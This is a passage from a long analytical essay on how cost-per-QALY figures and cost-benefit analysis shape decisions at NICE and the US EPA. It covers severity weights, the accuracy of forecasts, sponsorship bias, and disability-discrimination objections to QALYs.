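The main multiplier is for severity. Analysts estimate two totals of discounted QALYs: what patients can expect with current care, and what people of the same age and sex could expect without the condition. The difference is the absolute shortfall, and dividing it by the second total gives the proportional shortfall. NICE multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 85%. The multiplier rises to 1.7 if the absolute shortfall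 is at least 18 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 95%.

In the example above, current care gives patients about 1.9 discounted QALYs. Younger patients who could expect 15 QALYs without the disease lose 13.1, or 87%, and qualify for the 1.2 weight, which lowers the cost per QALY from £35,800 to about £29,800. Older patients who could expect only 12 lose 10.1, or 84%, and get no extra weight. The drug has the same benefit and price for both groups, but its cost per QALY is within NICE's range only for the younger patients.

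In 2022, the severity weights replaced an end-of-life rule under which committees gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that added at least three months of life for patients with less than two years to live. NICE designed the new weights to keep the average weight per decision, and so the approximate cost to the NHS, the same. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues report in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that it succeeded. The average was 1.116 when they applied the new weights to earlier decisions, and 1.125 in 91 decisions made after the change.

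Some patients were worse off even though the average stayed the same. Wailoo and colleagues calculate that, among the older decisions that met the end-of-life rule, 72% would have received a weight of only 1.2 under the new system, as Enhertu did in 2024, and 20% would have received 1.7. Patients with serious conditions from childhood did better, since only the young have 18 discounted QALYs to lose. The ABPI complains that 72% of eligible topics in its own analysis received no severity weight. NICE never intended most treatments to qualify, so this doesn't show that the policy has failed, though it is a fair objection to where NICE drew the lines.

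For ultra-rare diseases, NICE runs a separate programme with a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. Committees can go above £100,000 only when a treatment gains each patient more than ten QALYs. NICE justifies the higher range on the grounds that medicines for very small groups are hard to develop and evidence is hard to gather. This explains why the drugs are expensive, but not why a year of life should be worth more when the patient's disease is rare. If the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, a drug at £300,000 per QALY displaces about 15 QALYs for each one it gains. The public may not support the higher range. *Societal views on orphan drugs* (Desser et al., 2010), a survey of Norwegians, found little sign that people wanted to favour patients because their disease was rare.

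NICE also treats future costs and benefits differently for some cures, which it says leads the NHS to pay about 10% more for them on average. Its committees can accept a higher price when a disease involves serious health inequalities, as they did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.

After these adjustments, a committee still has to decide what to recommend. It hears from patients, carers and doctors, and considers how the treatment performs outside clinical trials (NICE, 2025). It can also choose a threshold within the range, and often chooses a low one when the evidence is weak. The ABPI found that committees used the lower end of the range, or a threshold below £20,000, in 56% of the topics it analysed. A company whose drug costs £29,000 per QALY therefore can't count on approval, even though that is below the top of the old range.

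### Do people value health this way?

Multiplying a weight by a length of time assumes that the weight stays the same however long the health state lasts. On this assumption, someone who would give up two years out of ten to escape back pain should also be willing to give up six months out of two and a half years, or eight years out of forty. Economists call this constant proportional trade-off. NICE lists it in its draft methods as an assumption behind the QALY, and asks for evidence where it doesn't hold.

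People's choices often violate the QALY's assumption that a year in a given state of health is worth the same however long the state lasts. In *Speech and Survival* (1981), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx and to choose between surgery that would take away their voice and radiation that offered a lower chance of survival. Many would give up some years of life to keep their speech if they had long to live, but almost none would if they had five years or less. In *Attitudes toward quality of survival* (1982), Heather Sutherland and colleagues found that some people would accept a very bad state of health for a limited time but would then rather die than stay in it, so extra years in that state would make their lives worse.

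These results suggest that weights from ten-year interviews may undervalue extra months for people close to death. But Arthur Attema and Werner Brouwer's *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (2010) found that respondents gave a state a higher weight when it lasted longer, the opposite of what McNeil's volunteers implied. Using a single weight for every duration is clearly a simplification, but because these findings conflict, it is hard to say how NICE should correct its weights.

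Adding the years together requires another assumption, additive independence, which means that a year's value doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. Six months of harsh chemotherapy would then be equally bad whether the patient went on to recover or die. This seems implausible, since hope and dread are part of how people experience an illness. Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues tested the assumption in *Can preference scores for discrete states be used to derive preference scores for an entire path of events?* (1997), using choices about prenatal diagnosis. Women's scores for the separate events poorly predicted their scores for the whole sequence.

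The last step is to add up QALYs across people. If every QALY counts equally, a treatment that gives ten people one QALY each is as good as one that gives a thousand people 0.01 each, about three and a half days of full health. Paul Dolan, Rebecca Shaw and colleagues (2005) reviewed the surveys on this question in *QALY maximisation and people's preferences* and concluded that most people do not value health gains this way. Respondents gave less value to each further gain for the same person, and more to gains for people whose lifetime health was worse. They also wanted to reduce inequalities in health.

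Some economists reply that a public body shouldn't copy every preference it finds in a survey. The health economist Alan Williams defended counting all QALYs equally as an egalitarian starting point, because it gives a year of healthy life the same value for a banker and a cleaner. That is a good reason to reject weights based on income or status, but it doesn't settle whether NICE should help the worst off first. NICE gives them some priority through its severity weights. It set the size of those weights to keep the average weight the same as under the end-of-life rule, not by measuring how much priority the public wants to give.

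## How far do the numbers decide, and how accurate have they been?

Officials who use these scores usually describe them as one consideration among several. One way to test this is to check how often someone could have predicted the decision from the score alone.

### Predicting NICE's decisions

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues ran this test in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (2014), with funding from a consortium of drug companies. They split the appraisals NICE had published by the end of 2011 into 763 yes-or-no decisions, each about one treatment for one group of patients. In about 430 of these, the treatment worked better than the alternative, cost more, and had a usable cost per QALY. The researchers used those decisions to fit a logistic regression, an equation that turns a treatment's cost per QALY into a probability that NICE will recommend it.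 They counted a prediction as correct if NICE made the decision that was more likely according to the equation.

Cost per QALY alone predicted 82% of the decisions. Adding other facts, such as the disease, the amount of evidence and whether the patients were children, raised this to about 85%. Those other facts alone predicted 73%. Each extra £1,000 per QALY cut the odds of approval by about 7%, so an extra £10,000 roughly halved them.

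The 82% slightly overstates the equation's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same decisions they had used to fit it. But for 45% of the decisions with usable figures, NICE's documents gave more than one cost per QALY, and an outsider could not always tell which one the committee believed. Dakin and colleagues suggest this ambiguity may explain about two thirds of the wrong predictions. In another 161 of the 763 decisions, about a fifth, cost-effectiveness played no part. The committee turned the treatment down for lack of clinical evidence, or decided on clinical grounds, for instance because patients could not take any of the alternatives.

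The threshold NICE applied in practice was also well above its official range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. A treatment had an even chance of approval at between £39,000 and £44,000 per QALY. That figure varied by disease, from about £20,000 for respiratory conditions to £46,000 for cancer and £56,000 for musculoskeletal disease. Some of the gap probably reflects factors the researchers could not measure well, such as severity and innovation. NICE has since adopted fixed multipliers that build some of this judgement into the score.

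By December 2025, NICE was recommending 91% of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year. The rate is probably this high because companies know the threshold range and set their confidential discounts to fall within it. In that case, the threshold still matters, but it mostly affects prices and only occasionally produces a refusal.

### What American law lets the number do

American regulators have no common threshold, and the weight of a cost-benefit analysis depends on the statute behind the rule. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes several ways of handling costs and benefits under the Clean Air Act alone.

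| What the EPA is deciding | Role of cost |
|---|---|
| Limits on common pollutants in outdoor air | The EPA may not consider it |
| Emission limits for new industrial sources | The EPA must consider it, but need not weigh it against health benefits |
| Emission limits for new vehicles | The EPA must consider the cost of the technology and allow time to develop it |
| Whether to regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants | The EPA must consider it, and may choose how |

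The first row comes from *Whitman*, the 2001 ruling that made the EPA set its particle limit on health grounds alone. In the Clean Air Act, Congress had told the agency to choose limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Congress had expressly allowed the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, so the justices would not infer the same permission from a passage about health. The ruling was unanimous, according to EPA's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

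Excluding costs from a decision does not always produce more protection. From 1970 the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants, such as carcinogens, with an "ample margin of safety", but for many of them the only safe level seemed to be zero. The agency had issued only eight standards by 1990, according to Arnold & Porter. Congress then told it to start from what the best-controlled plants already achieved, which avoided both a safety test that seemed impossible to meet and the need to put a monetary value on cancer cases.

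The last row comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. The EPA itself estimated that regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year, and the benefits it could quantify from cutting the hazardous pollutants themselves were only $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment would also remove fine particles and sulphur dioxide, and including those reductions raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

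The Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that nobody would call it rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefits, and that the agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate. The majority did not require a formal analysis that put a money value on every effect. It also declined to uphold the rule on the ground that total estimated benefits exceeded costs, because a court can uphold an agency only on the grounds the agency gave, and the EPA had conceded that its cost-benefit analysis "played no role" in the finding. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the agency had considered costs repeatedly at later stages and had produced a rule that might prevent as many as 11,000 early deaths a year.

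The EPA's cost-benefit estimate strongly supported its rule, but the agency lost partly because it had said the estimate did not matter. The estimate also depended heavily on the benefits from reducing particles. The rule returns about four to nine times its cost if those benefits are counted, and less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar if they are not.

Apart from statutes like these, the duty to compare costs with benefits comes from presidential orders. Clinton's 1993 order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. An agency that skips the analysis answers to the White House, which can delay the rule. This is why the EPA could change its practice in January 2026 without approval from Congress or a court.

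### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

The change came in a rule on stationary combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate power for industry. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost industry roughly $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. The agency also estimated the tons of nitrogen oxides that the rule would prevent and described the pollution's health effects in words, but it put no dollar value on the health benefits.

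The agency said its earlier single estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" about fine particles and ozone. It also doubted whether analysts should count the benefits of further cleaning air that already met the national standard, or of reducing particles when a rule was aimed at something else. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not putting a monetary value on a health effect doesn't mean ignoring it.

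Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answered these points one by one in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, written for the research institute Resources for the Future. Hubbell once led the team that built the EPA's software for estimating health benefits, so he was defending his own work, but readers can check most of the paper's claims.

On precision, they reply that the EPA had published ranges for decades. Its software produces a spread of results alongside each central estimate, and the agency routinely showed how the total changed under other assumptions about the health studies or the discount rate. For deaths from particle pollution, it reported separate results from two large studies and warned readers not to average them. According to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology, the two studies used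 in the agency's 2024 analysis of turbines followed 1.6 million adults and 68.5 million people on Medicare, respectively.

Hubbell and Krupnick point out that an "adequate margin of safety" is a policy judgement, and that particles are not necessarily harmless in air that meets the standard. The research the EPA reviewed in 2024 supported a straight-line relationship between exposure and deaths with no safe threshold, although the agency accepted that the shape of the line was less certain below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. Hubbell and Krupnick also address benefits from pollutants that a rule doesn't target, citing Circular A-4, in which the White House tells agencies to look beyond direct benefits and costs.

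Their strongest point is that if uncertainty is a reason to leave out a figure, it applies to costs as well as benefits. The turbine analysis spent six lines on the uncertainty in its cost estimates and concluded that they might be too high, but still reported them.

The EPA did have some grounds to complain about how officials had publicized the old numbers. When the agency tightened the particle standard in 2024, it announced "up to" 4,500 fewer early deaths, $46 billion in net benefits and as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. The press release gave only the top of the range, though the analysis also supported a much lower figure of about $37 per dollar. Since the analysis already contained that figure, only the press release needed correcting.

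Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory office under George W. Bush, is more sympathetic to the agency. In The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, she argues that the EPA has long handled uncertainty with assumptions that err towards higher risk, and that combining several of them can exaggerate the total. For smaller rules, the agency multiplies each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, without accounting for who lives downwind. It assumes that particles of ordinary dust are as harmful as toxic ones. It also assumes that the link between particles and deaths holds at concentrations lower than researchers have studied, and it values every death equally, even when the victim was old and had little time left.

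She adds that fine particles account for half the benefits of all federal regulation in the White House's tally, and finds it hard to believe that one pollutant could matter as much as food, workplaces, transport and drinking water combined. This argument is weaker than her others, because almost everyone breathes fine particles all the time, so even a small effect on each person's risk of death adds up to a very large total. Her other criticisms are about assumptions that analysts can change, and she draws the natural conclusion that the EPA should publish most-likely estimates with honest ranges and fund research on which particles do the harm. She says that removing the benefits altogether cannot be the solution. In *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kemp and Van Doren (2025) made a similar complaint about hidden uncertainty and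 also wanted the EPA to weigh costs explicitly and deal with every form of uncertainty.

Caroline Cecot, a law professor and former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, thinks the old methods needed much less defending. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, published in The Regulatory Review, she notes that the agency cited general uncertainty but no new evidence or newly discovered flaw. She mainly objects to the claim that leaving out the money value is neutral. Officials and readers give deaths less weight when costs appear in dollars and deaths are only described in words, and she says agencies know this. In her view, a president may choose a policy that lets more people die but should defend that choice openly.

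Arnold & Porter regard much of the outcry as misplaced, since the EPA could not lawfully have based the turbine limits on a comparison of costs with health benefits. They also ask how much it matters whether an agency reports avoided deaths in dollars or just reports the deaths. That is a fair question about monetising, but it doesn't do much to justify the EPA's analysis. Even if the EPA distrusted the value of a statistical life, it could still have estimated how many people the rule would save, but it quantified only the tons of pollution.

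The analysis matters even though it lacks legal force. It lets officials compare stricter and looser versions of a rule, and lets the public see what they are getting. Hubbell and Krupnick recall that Resources for the Future examined rules the first Trump administration was considering repealing. For a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production, industry's savings alone favoured repeal, but including the lost benefits showed that repeal would leave the country worse off.

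It is uncertain whether a court would object. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) says there is at least an argument that the EPA's move conflicts with two Supreme Court cases. In *Michigan*, Scalia counted harm to human health among the costs an agency must consider, and in an earlier case on benzene the Court called on agencies to quantify the risks of toxic chemicals. But *Michigan* also left agencies free to decide how to account for cost, and an agency could say that it had considered the deaths without putting a dollar value on them. The practice has meanwhile spread. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the EPA also gave no figure for health effects when it set weaker limits for municipal waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024, or when it proposed looser controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen.

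### Ministers raise NICE's range

On 1 December 2025, alongside its trade deal with the United States, the British government announced that NICE's standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY in April 2026. NICE had always set the range itself. It explained beforehand that it could not adopt the new one until the health secretary directed it to, and that the government first had to propose new regulations to give ministers that power.

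The case for the increase was mostly economic. NICE said in its announcement that the new range aims to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy, and its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said that in a tax-funded health service it is right for the government to decide how much to spend on health. Patients would gain something too, since NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines each year. One could add that rising prices had made the old range steadily stricter in real terms.

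Roberts is right that ministers should set the health budget, but a ministerial direction doesn't change how much health the rest of the NHS can produce with £25,000. NICE says its committees must still consider this opportunity cost, "albeit at a higher value". If the York estimates are even roughly right, the increase moves the range further from the true opportunity cost.

The three to five extra medicines may also be the smaller part of the cost, because companies can now ask for higher prices for medicines that NICE would have approved anyway. If a drug gains its patients 1,000 QALYs in total, moving its price from the top of the old range to the top of the new one would bring its maker another £5 million. The drug's patients would get nothing extra for the higher price, while the same money could have gained other patients 250 QALYs at about £20,000 per QALY.

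If ministers add enough money to the NHS budget to cover the higher prices, the loss falls on taxpayers or other public services, and ministers may reasonably judge that the investment and trade are worth it. Otherwise, the loss falls on patients whom no one can identify, for the sake of an industrial policy. The government could have published estimates of both the loss and the gains. The committee's decision on each drug would still depend heavily on the drug's score, but in this case elected politicians decided what score was good enough, mostly for reasons the score doesn't measure.

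### How well have the forecasts turned out?

Approval by number also depends on reasonably accurate forecasts. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared agencies' cost forecasts for environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of the actual costs. They treated a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the actual cost. Of 25 rules, the agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of six. The other seven forecasts were about right or hard to classify.

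Agencies often overestimated the total cost of a rule because it removed less pollution than they expected, so the overestimates don't necessarily mean that regulation is a better bargain than agencies claim. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons of a pollutant at $500 a ton, for a total of $50 million. Some factories then close for other reasons and others ignore the rule, so it removes only 60,000 tons. The total cost is $30 million instead of $50 million, even though each ton cost what the agency predicted. The benefits are also 40% smaller than predicted, so the ratio of benefits to costs is unchanged. Harrington and colleagues therefore warn that agencies may have overestimated benefits along with costs.

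Agencies tended to overestimate the cost of cutting each ton of pollution when a rule used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. These rules let firms find the cheapest method, but engineers forecasting the cost can only price the methods they know about. Some agencies also published the highest plausible cost because the law encouraged them to, and some relaxed a rule after estimating its cost without updating the estimate.

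An agency can overestimate the cost of most rules without being biased. If a type of rule costs $80 million four times out of five and $180 million the fifth time, the average is $100 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million every time is unbiased, but its forecast is too high for four rules in five. Averages of ratios can also mislead. If an agency forecasts double the true cost of one rule and half the true cost of another, its average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.25, which looks like a tendency to overestimate even though the two errors are proportionally equal and in opposite directions.

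Benefits are much harder to check, because no one can identify a person who would have died of particle pollution without a given rule. Studies that allow for other changes have shown that life expectancy rose in American counties where fine particles fell, and Hubbell and Krupnick cite them in support of the EPA's methods. These studies are good evidence that cleaner air saves lives, but they don't test the forecast for any particular rule. Defenders also often quote large totals. A 2017 White House report, for example, put the benefits of 26 air rules at $181 billion to $665 billion and their costs at $42 billion to $50 billion. Reports of this kind largely add up the estimates that agencies made before the rules took effect, so they cannot show that those estimates were right.

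The errors go the other way in public construction, where the record is clearer because budgets and passenger numbers are easier to count than avoided deaths. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public investments of eight types, including railways, roads, bridges, dams and power plants. On average, every type cost more than forecast. Railways cost about 40% more and delivered about a third less benefit than forecast. Roads cost about a quarter more, but their benefits came close to the forecast.

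Errors of that size can reverse a decision. If a railway and a road were each forecast to return £2 in benefits for every pound spent, these average errors would reduce the railway's return to about 94 pence and the road's to about £1.55. The railway's costs to society would exceed its benefits, but an official who looked only at the forecasts would see two equally good projects.

Flyvbjerg and Bester blame the errors on optimism and on the incentives of promoters who want their projects to go ahead. They argue that analysts should correct new forecasts using the record of similar past projects, and that forecasters should face some consequences when they are badly wrong. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, had objected that Flyvbjerg's earlier work measured overruns from an early budget and so counted later design changes as estimating errors. This could account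 for some of the cost overruns, but it doesn't explain why so many fewer people than expected use the trains.

The interests of the people supplying the figures may help explain why cost forecasts for rules and railways have tended to err in opposite directions. Forecasts for rules have tended to be too high, and much of the information behind them comes from firms that must comply and would like the rule to be weaker. Railway forecasts have tended to be too low, and the people who supply them usually want the railway built. Technical surprises contribute to the errors in both cases, but they don't obviously explain the difference in direction.

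### Who does the sums?

Medicine offers the best evidence, since researchers have published thousands of cost-effectiveness studies, many with money from the company that sells the product. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies*, by Chaim Bell and colleagues (BMJ, 2006), reviewed 494 studies. About half of the reported ratios were below $20,000 per QALY. After adjusting for other differences, industry-funded studies had about twice the odds of reporting a ratio below $20,000 and about three times the odds of reporting one below $50,000.

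Feng Xie and Ting Zhou repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (BMJ, 2022), using a registry of 8,192 studies, of which industry had sponsored about 30%. Sponsored studies again had about twice the odds of a result below $50,000 per QALY, and over three times the odds of one below $150,000. Among studies in which the treatment improved health at extra cost, the sponsored ones reported a 33% lower cost per QALY on average. An error of that size would make a drug that truly costs £45,000 per QALY appear to cost about £30,000.

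None of this proves that companies distort their analyses. They may study products they already expect to look good, rather than pay to study ones that are plainly poor value, and they may drop or delay disappointing studies. These practices would produce the same pattern even if every published calculation were sound. But an analysis of a new drug involves dozens of defensible choices, such as how to extend a survival curve beyond the trial, and an analyst can favour the sponsor in each one without making a mistake that a referee would catch.

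NICE expects this, so an independent academic group examines the model the company submits and runs its own version. The committee that rejected Enhertu in 2024 therefore had two figures to choose between. With only the company's figure, it might well have approved the drug.

### Is a disclosed number better than undisclosed judgement?

Defenders of these methods can concede most of what the evidence shows against them. They say the numbers are often wrong and sometimes slanted, but that other people can inspect them and redo the calculations. An official who relies on experience and good sense may be just as wrong or biased, and outsiders have much less to examine. Dudley makes this case for cost-benefit analysis, describing it as, at its best, a transparent account of what is known about each option, including its unintended effects.

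The record supports the argument that writing down numbers makes decisions easier to check later. Flyvbjerg and Bester could measure the errors of railway planners only because the planners had written down a forecast. The York estimates of how much health other patients lost through NICE's decisions also depended on recorded figures. Numbers can also help reveal the judgement applied around them. Dakin and colleagues found that NICE would accept more than twice as much per QALY for musculoskeletal disease as for respiratory disease, which it had never announced and perhaps no one on its committees intended. They could find this pattern because each decision had a recorded cost per QALY.

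But the argument holds only when the numbers are disclosed. The confidential discount on Enhertu, for example, kept its cost per QALY secret. Contesting a number also takes skill and money. A drug company or an electricity producer can hire economists to rebuild a model, while the residents near a power plant generally can't. When only one side can afford to challenge a figure, the figure will tend to move in that side's favour. An independent group like the one NICE uses partly solves this problem, because it challenges figures at public expense.

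The comparison is also a little unfair because it sets numbers against an official's private hunch, when officials can explain their judgements publicly. The EPA must set its air-quality limits without weighing costs, but it still publishes the health evidence and its reasons, and opponents challenge them in court. Some errors are harder to detect when the reasoning is in words, since a phrase like "adequate margin of safety" is compatible with almost any outcome, while a forecast of 2,000 fewer deaths can at least in principle turn out to be false.

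That advantage is worth little unless someone checks afterwards, which seldom happens. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers peer-reviewed studies of the actual costs of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examined how firms had complied, and only some offered evidence on the cost per unit of pollution control.

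## Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

Using cost per QALY to decide who gets treatment can be unfair to some patients, even when the figure is accurate, published and checked by outsiders. Suppose that a £200,000 treatment would give each of two people ten more years of life. One would spend those years in full health, which has a weight of 1.0. The other has a disability that the treatment does not relieve, and would spend them at a weight of 0.6. The first gains 10 QALYs at £20,000 each, and the second gains 6 at £33,333 each. Until 2026, £33,333 was above NICE's normal range, and it is now near the top. The NHS might therefore refuse the disabled person a treatment that it gave the other, although it costs the same and adds the same number of years.

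NICE judges a treatment for everyone with a given condition rather than scoring patients individually, so a wheelchair user with breast cancer has the same claim to a recommended drug as any other woman with breast cancer. The lower weight matters most when the disease itself disables people. A drug that let people with muscular dystrophy live ten years longer, without restoring their strength, would look like the second case.

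### Double jeopardy

The philosopher John Harris named this objection "double jeopardy". Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, described an accident victim whom doctors could save, but only for a life with paraplegia. She has already lost much of her health in the accident, and the lower weight that QALYs give to life with paraplegia then counts against her when she needs treatment to stay alive.

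Harris did not object to using QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient. A patient who would prefer a short healthy life to a longer one in severe discomfort wants the treatment with more QALYs. But she can prefer this for herself without agreeing that the money to give her three uncomfortable years should be spent on one healthy year for a stranger while she dies.

He illustrated this with seven dying patients. Treatment would give six of them one more year each and the seventh, George, seven more years, but George's operation costs five times as much as each of the others. If treating each of the six costs £10,000, George's years cost about £7,100 each and everyone else's cost £10,000. A health service that wanted the most years for its money would treat George first, though the £50,000 spent on him could have saved five of the others. All seven might prefer seven years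 to one for themselves, but those five could still object to George being treated first.

This part of the argument succeeds, because what people want for themselves doesn't settle who should go without treatment. Defenders of QALYs therefore need a separate argument about fairness. Harris's own proposal is harder to accept. He held that all lives count equally, and that a health service should save as many lives as it can, whatever their quality or expected length, before improving lives. If the health budget ran out, he wanted the government to take money from other budgets, including defence.

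In *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, John, Millum and Wasserman (2016) reply that most people would rather cure many patients of lifelong pain than keep one person alive for a few more days. Harris allowed some such exceptions but gave no principle for limiting them. It is also unclear how to count the lives saved when a patient in intensive care needs a ventilator, a feeding tube and eight drugs, and would die if any one were missing.

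Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied to Harris in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995), pointing out that QALYs often favour disabled people, who have more health to gain. Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015), a handout for philosophy students, tabulates their examples. Karen is paraplegic, Lisa has a limp, and each could have a $10,000 treatment that would help for forty years. Karen's treatment would raise her quality-of-life weight from 0.50 to 0.75 and gain 10 QALYs, while Lisa's would raise hers from 0.95 to 1.00 and gain 2. QALYs favour the less disabled patient in a second example, where Michelle, who is paraplegic, and Nina, who has a limp, each need a heart transplant to live another forty years. Michelle's transplant would gain 20 QALYs and Nina's would gain 38.

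Singer and his colleagues accepted that Michelle would lose to Nina, and argued that this was fair. They tested fairness with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone with an even chance of being either of the two £200,000 patients can expect 5 QALYs from a rule that saves the healthy one, 3 from a rule that saves the disabled one, and 4 from a coin toss. An egoist seeking the highest expected gain would choose the first rule. *QALYs and the original position*, a set of Pomona College course notes, observes that Singer and his colleagues never presented their argument as an expected-utility calculation, although that seems the best way to reach their conclusion.

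The calculation is less convincing when it covers whole lives. John and colleagues suppose that both patients are 40, either would live to 80 if saved, and the disabled patient's weight is 0.55 throughout life. A rule that saves the healthy patient offers an even chance of a life worth 80 QALYs or one worth 22. A rule that saves the disabled patient offers an even chance of 44 or 40. The first rule has the higher average, 51 against 42, but it gives the shorter life to the person whose life is also harder. A cautious egoist could reasonably choose the second, and Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

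Harris rejected the veil-of-ignorance test altogether. According to the Pomona notes, he argued in his 1995 reply that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, and that people behind the veil might agree to something as unjust as slavery. He preferred random selection, arguing that it leaves everyone eligible to survive. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that a 100% chance of a 50% chance of survival is still only a 50% chance.

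The philosopher Richard Chappell defends QALYs without relying on a veil of ignorance. In *The double jeopardy objection to QALYs* (2014), he argues that the method never reduces the value of a benefit because the recipient was badly off beforehand. He says it gives a lower score to treatments that leave people with a lower quality of life because those treatments do less good. A disabled patient whose disability the treatment would also cure gains the full 10 QALYs, just as the healthy patient does. Chappell is right about how the score works, but the distinction is little comfort to someone whose disability is permanent, because every treatment that saves her life leaves her disabled and so scores lower.

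### Does the public know what it is judging?

In *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, took up the philosophers' objection and advised Congress to prohibit Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, from using QALYs.

Its main example concerns two wheelchair users, Connie and Bill, who each have a quality-of-life weight of 0.5 and four years to live. New drugs would let both live for twenty years. Connie's would leave her disability as it is, for a gain of 8 QALYs. Bill's would also restore him to full health, for a gain of 18. If the drugs cost the same and the insurer can afford only one, it will choose Bill's to maximize QALYs. A cost-per-QALY threshold is less harsh than a forced choice between the two. If each drug costs $200,000,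 Connie's costs $25,000 per QALY and Bill's about $11,100, so an insurer willing to pay $30,000 per QALY would cover both.

The council also cited refusals of drugs in countries that use QALYs, and worse outcomes for British than American patients with lung cancer. The cancer comparison is weak evidence, since survival also depends on how early doctors find the disease and how well hospitals treat it, but the arithmetic of Connie and Bill doesn't depend on it. Many American insurers consult the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) for its reports on drug value. ICER called the council's concerns about access legitimate but its recommendation unfortunate. It argued that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves or harms their quality of life, and that abandoning QALYs means rejecting their experience.

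The council's second complaint was about the weights. The worst answer on mobility in the older EQ-5D questionnaire was "confined to bed", which does not describe someone who gets around well in a wheelchair. The questionnaire also leaves out ramps, money and friends, all of which affect how well a disabled person lives. Most studies take their weights from members of the public who have never lived with the condition.

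Patients and the public can disagree widely about how much weight to give a year of life in a particular health state. In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978), David Sackett and George Torrance found that the public gave life on dialysis a weight of about 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it about 0.56. A £100,000 treatment that gave a dialysis patient ten more years would cost about £25,600 per QALY using the public's weight and about £17,900 using the patients'. Dolders and colleagues (2006) later pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant difference between the two groups, but Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) found that patients gave somewhat higher weights.

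For *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. About 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, far more than many outsiders would have predicted. Satisfied respondents tended to describe a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relations with the people around them. The study can't show that disability makes no difference to quality of life, because it had no matched group of non-disabled people and nearly half of these respondents gave lower ratings. But it does make it hard to believe that serious disability usually ruins a life.

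The public can also underestimate how bad a condition is. Steven Pearson, ICER's president, told the council that healthy people may think of psoriasis as a mild rash until they talk to someone who has it.

The public's mistakes in valuing health states do the most harm where the weights fall below zero. Schneider's *The QALY is ableist* (2021) points out that adding years in such a state counts as a loss of health, although patients usually consider their lives well worth living. At −0.567, the lowest of the new British weights, ten more years would count as −5.67 QALYs. A treatment that did nothing else could not pass at any price, even if it were free and the patient wanted it. The case for overruling the public seems overwhelming here, at least when patients can say that they want to live.

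### Contentment or lowered expectations?

A man who has used a wheelchair for twenty years might give his life a weight of 0.9 where the public gives it 0.6. He may know something about his life that other people don't, but he may also have stopped hoping for things he would once have wanted badly. In the 1980s the economist Amartya Sen made famous the general warning that people who have always had little may learn to want little, and that their contentment is then poor evidence that they lack nothing.

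John and colleagues think standard weights for most disabilities are far too low, because healthy people underestimate how well they would adjust their goals. They also discuss Elizabeth Barnes's view that disability, like race or sexual orientation, is a mere difference that can make life harder without making it worse overall. On this view, there is no more reason to discount a disabled woman's satisfaction than a gay man's. John and colleagues find the view plausible for deafness in an inclusive community but not for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually takes away movement and causes early death.

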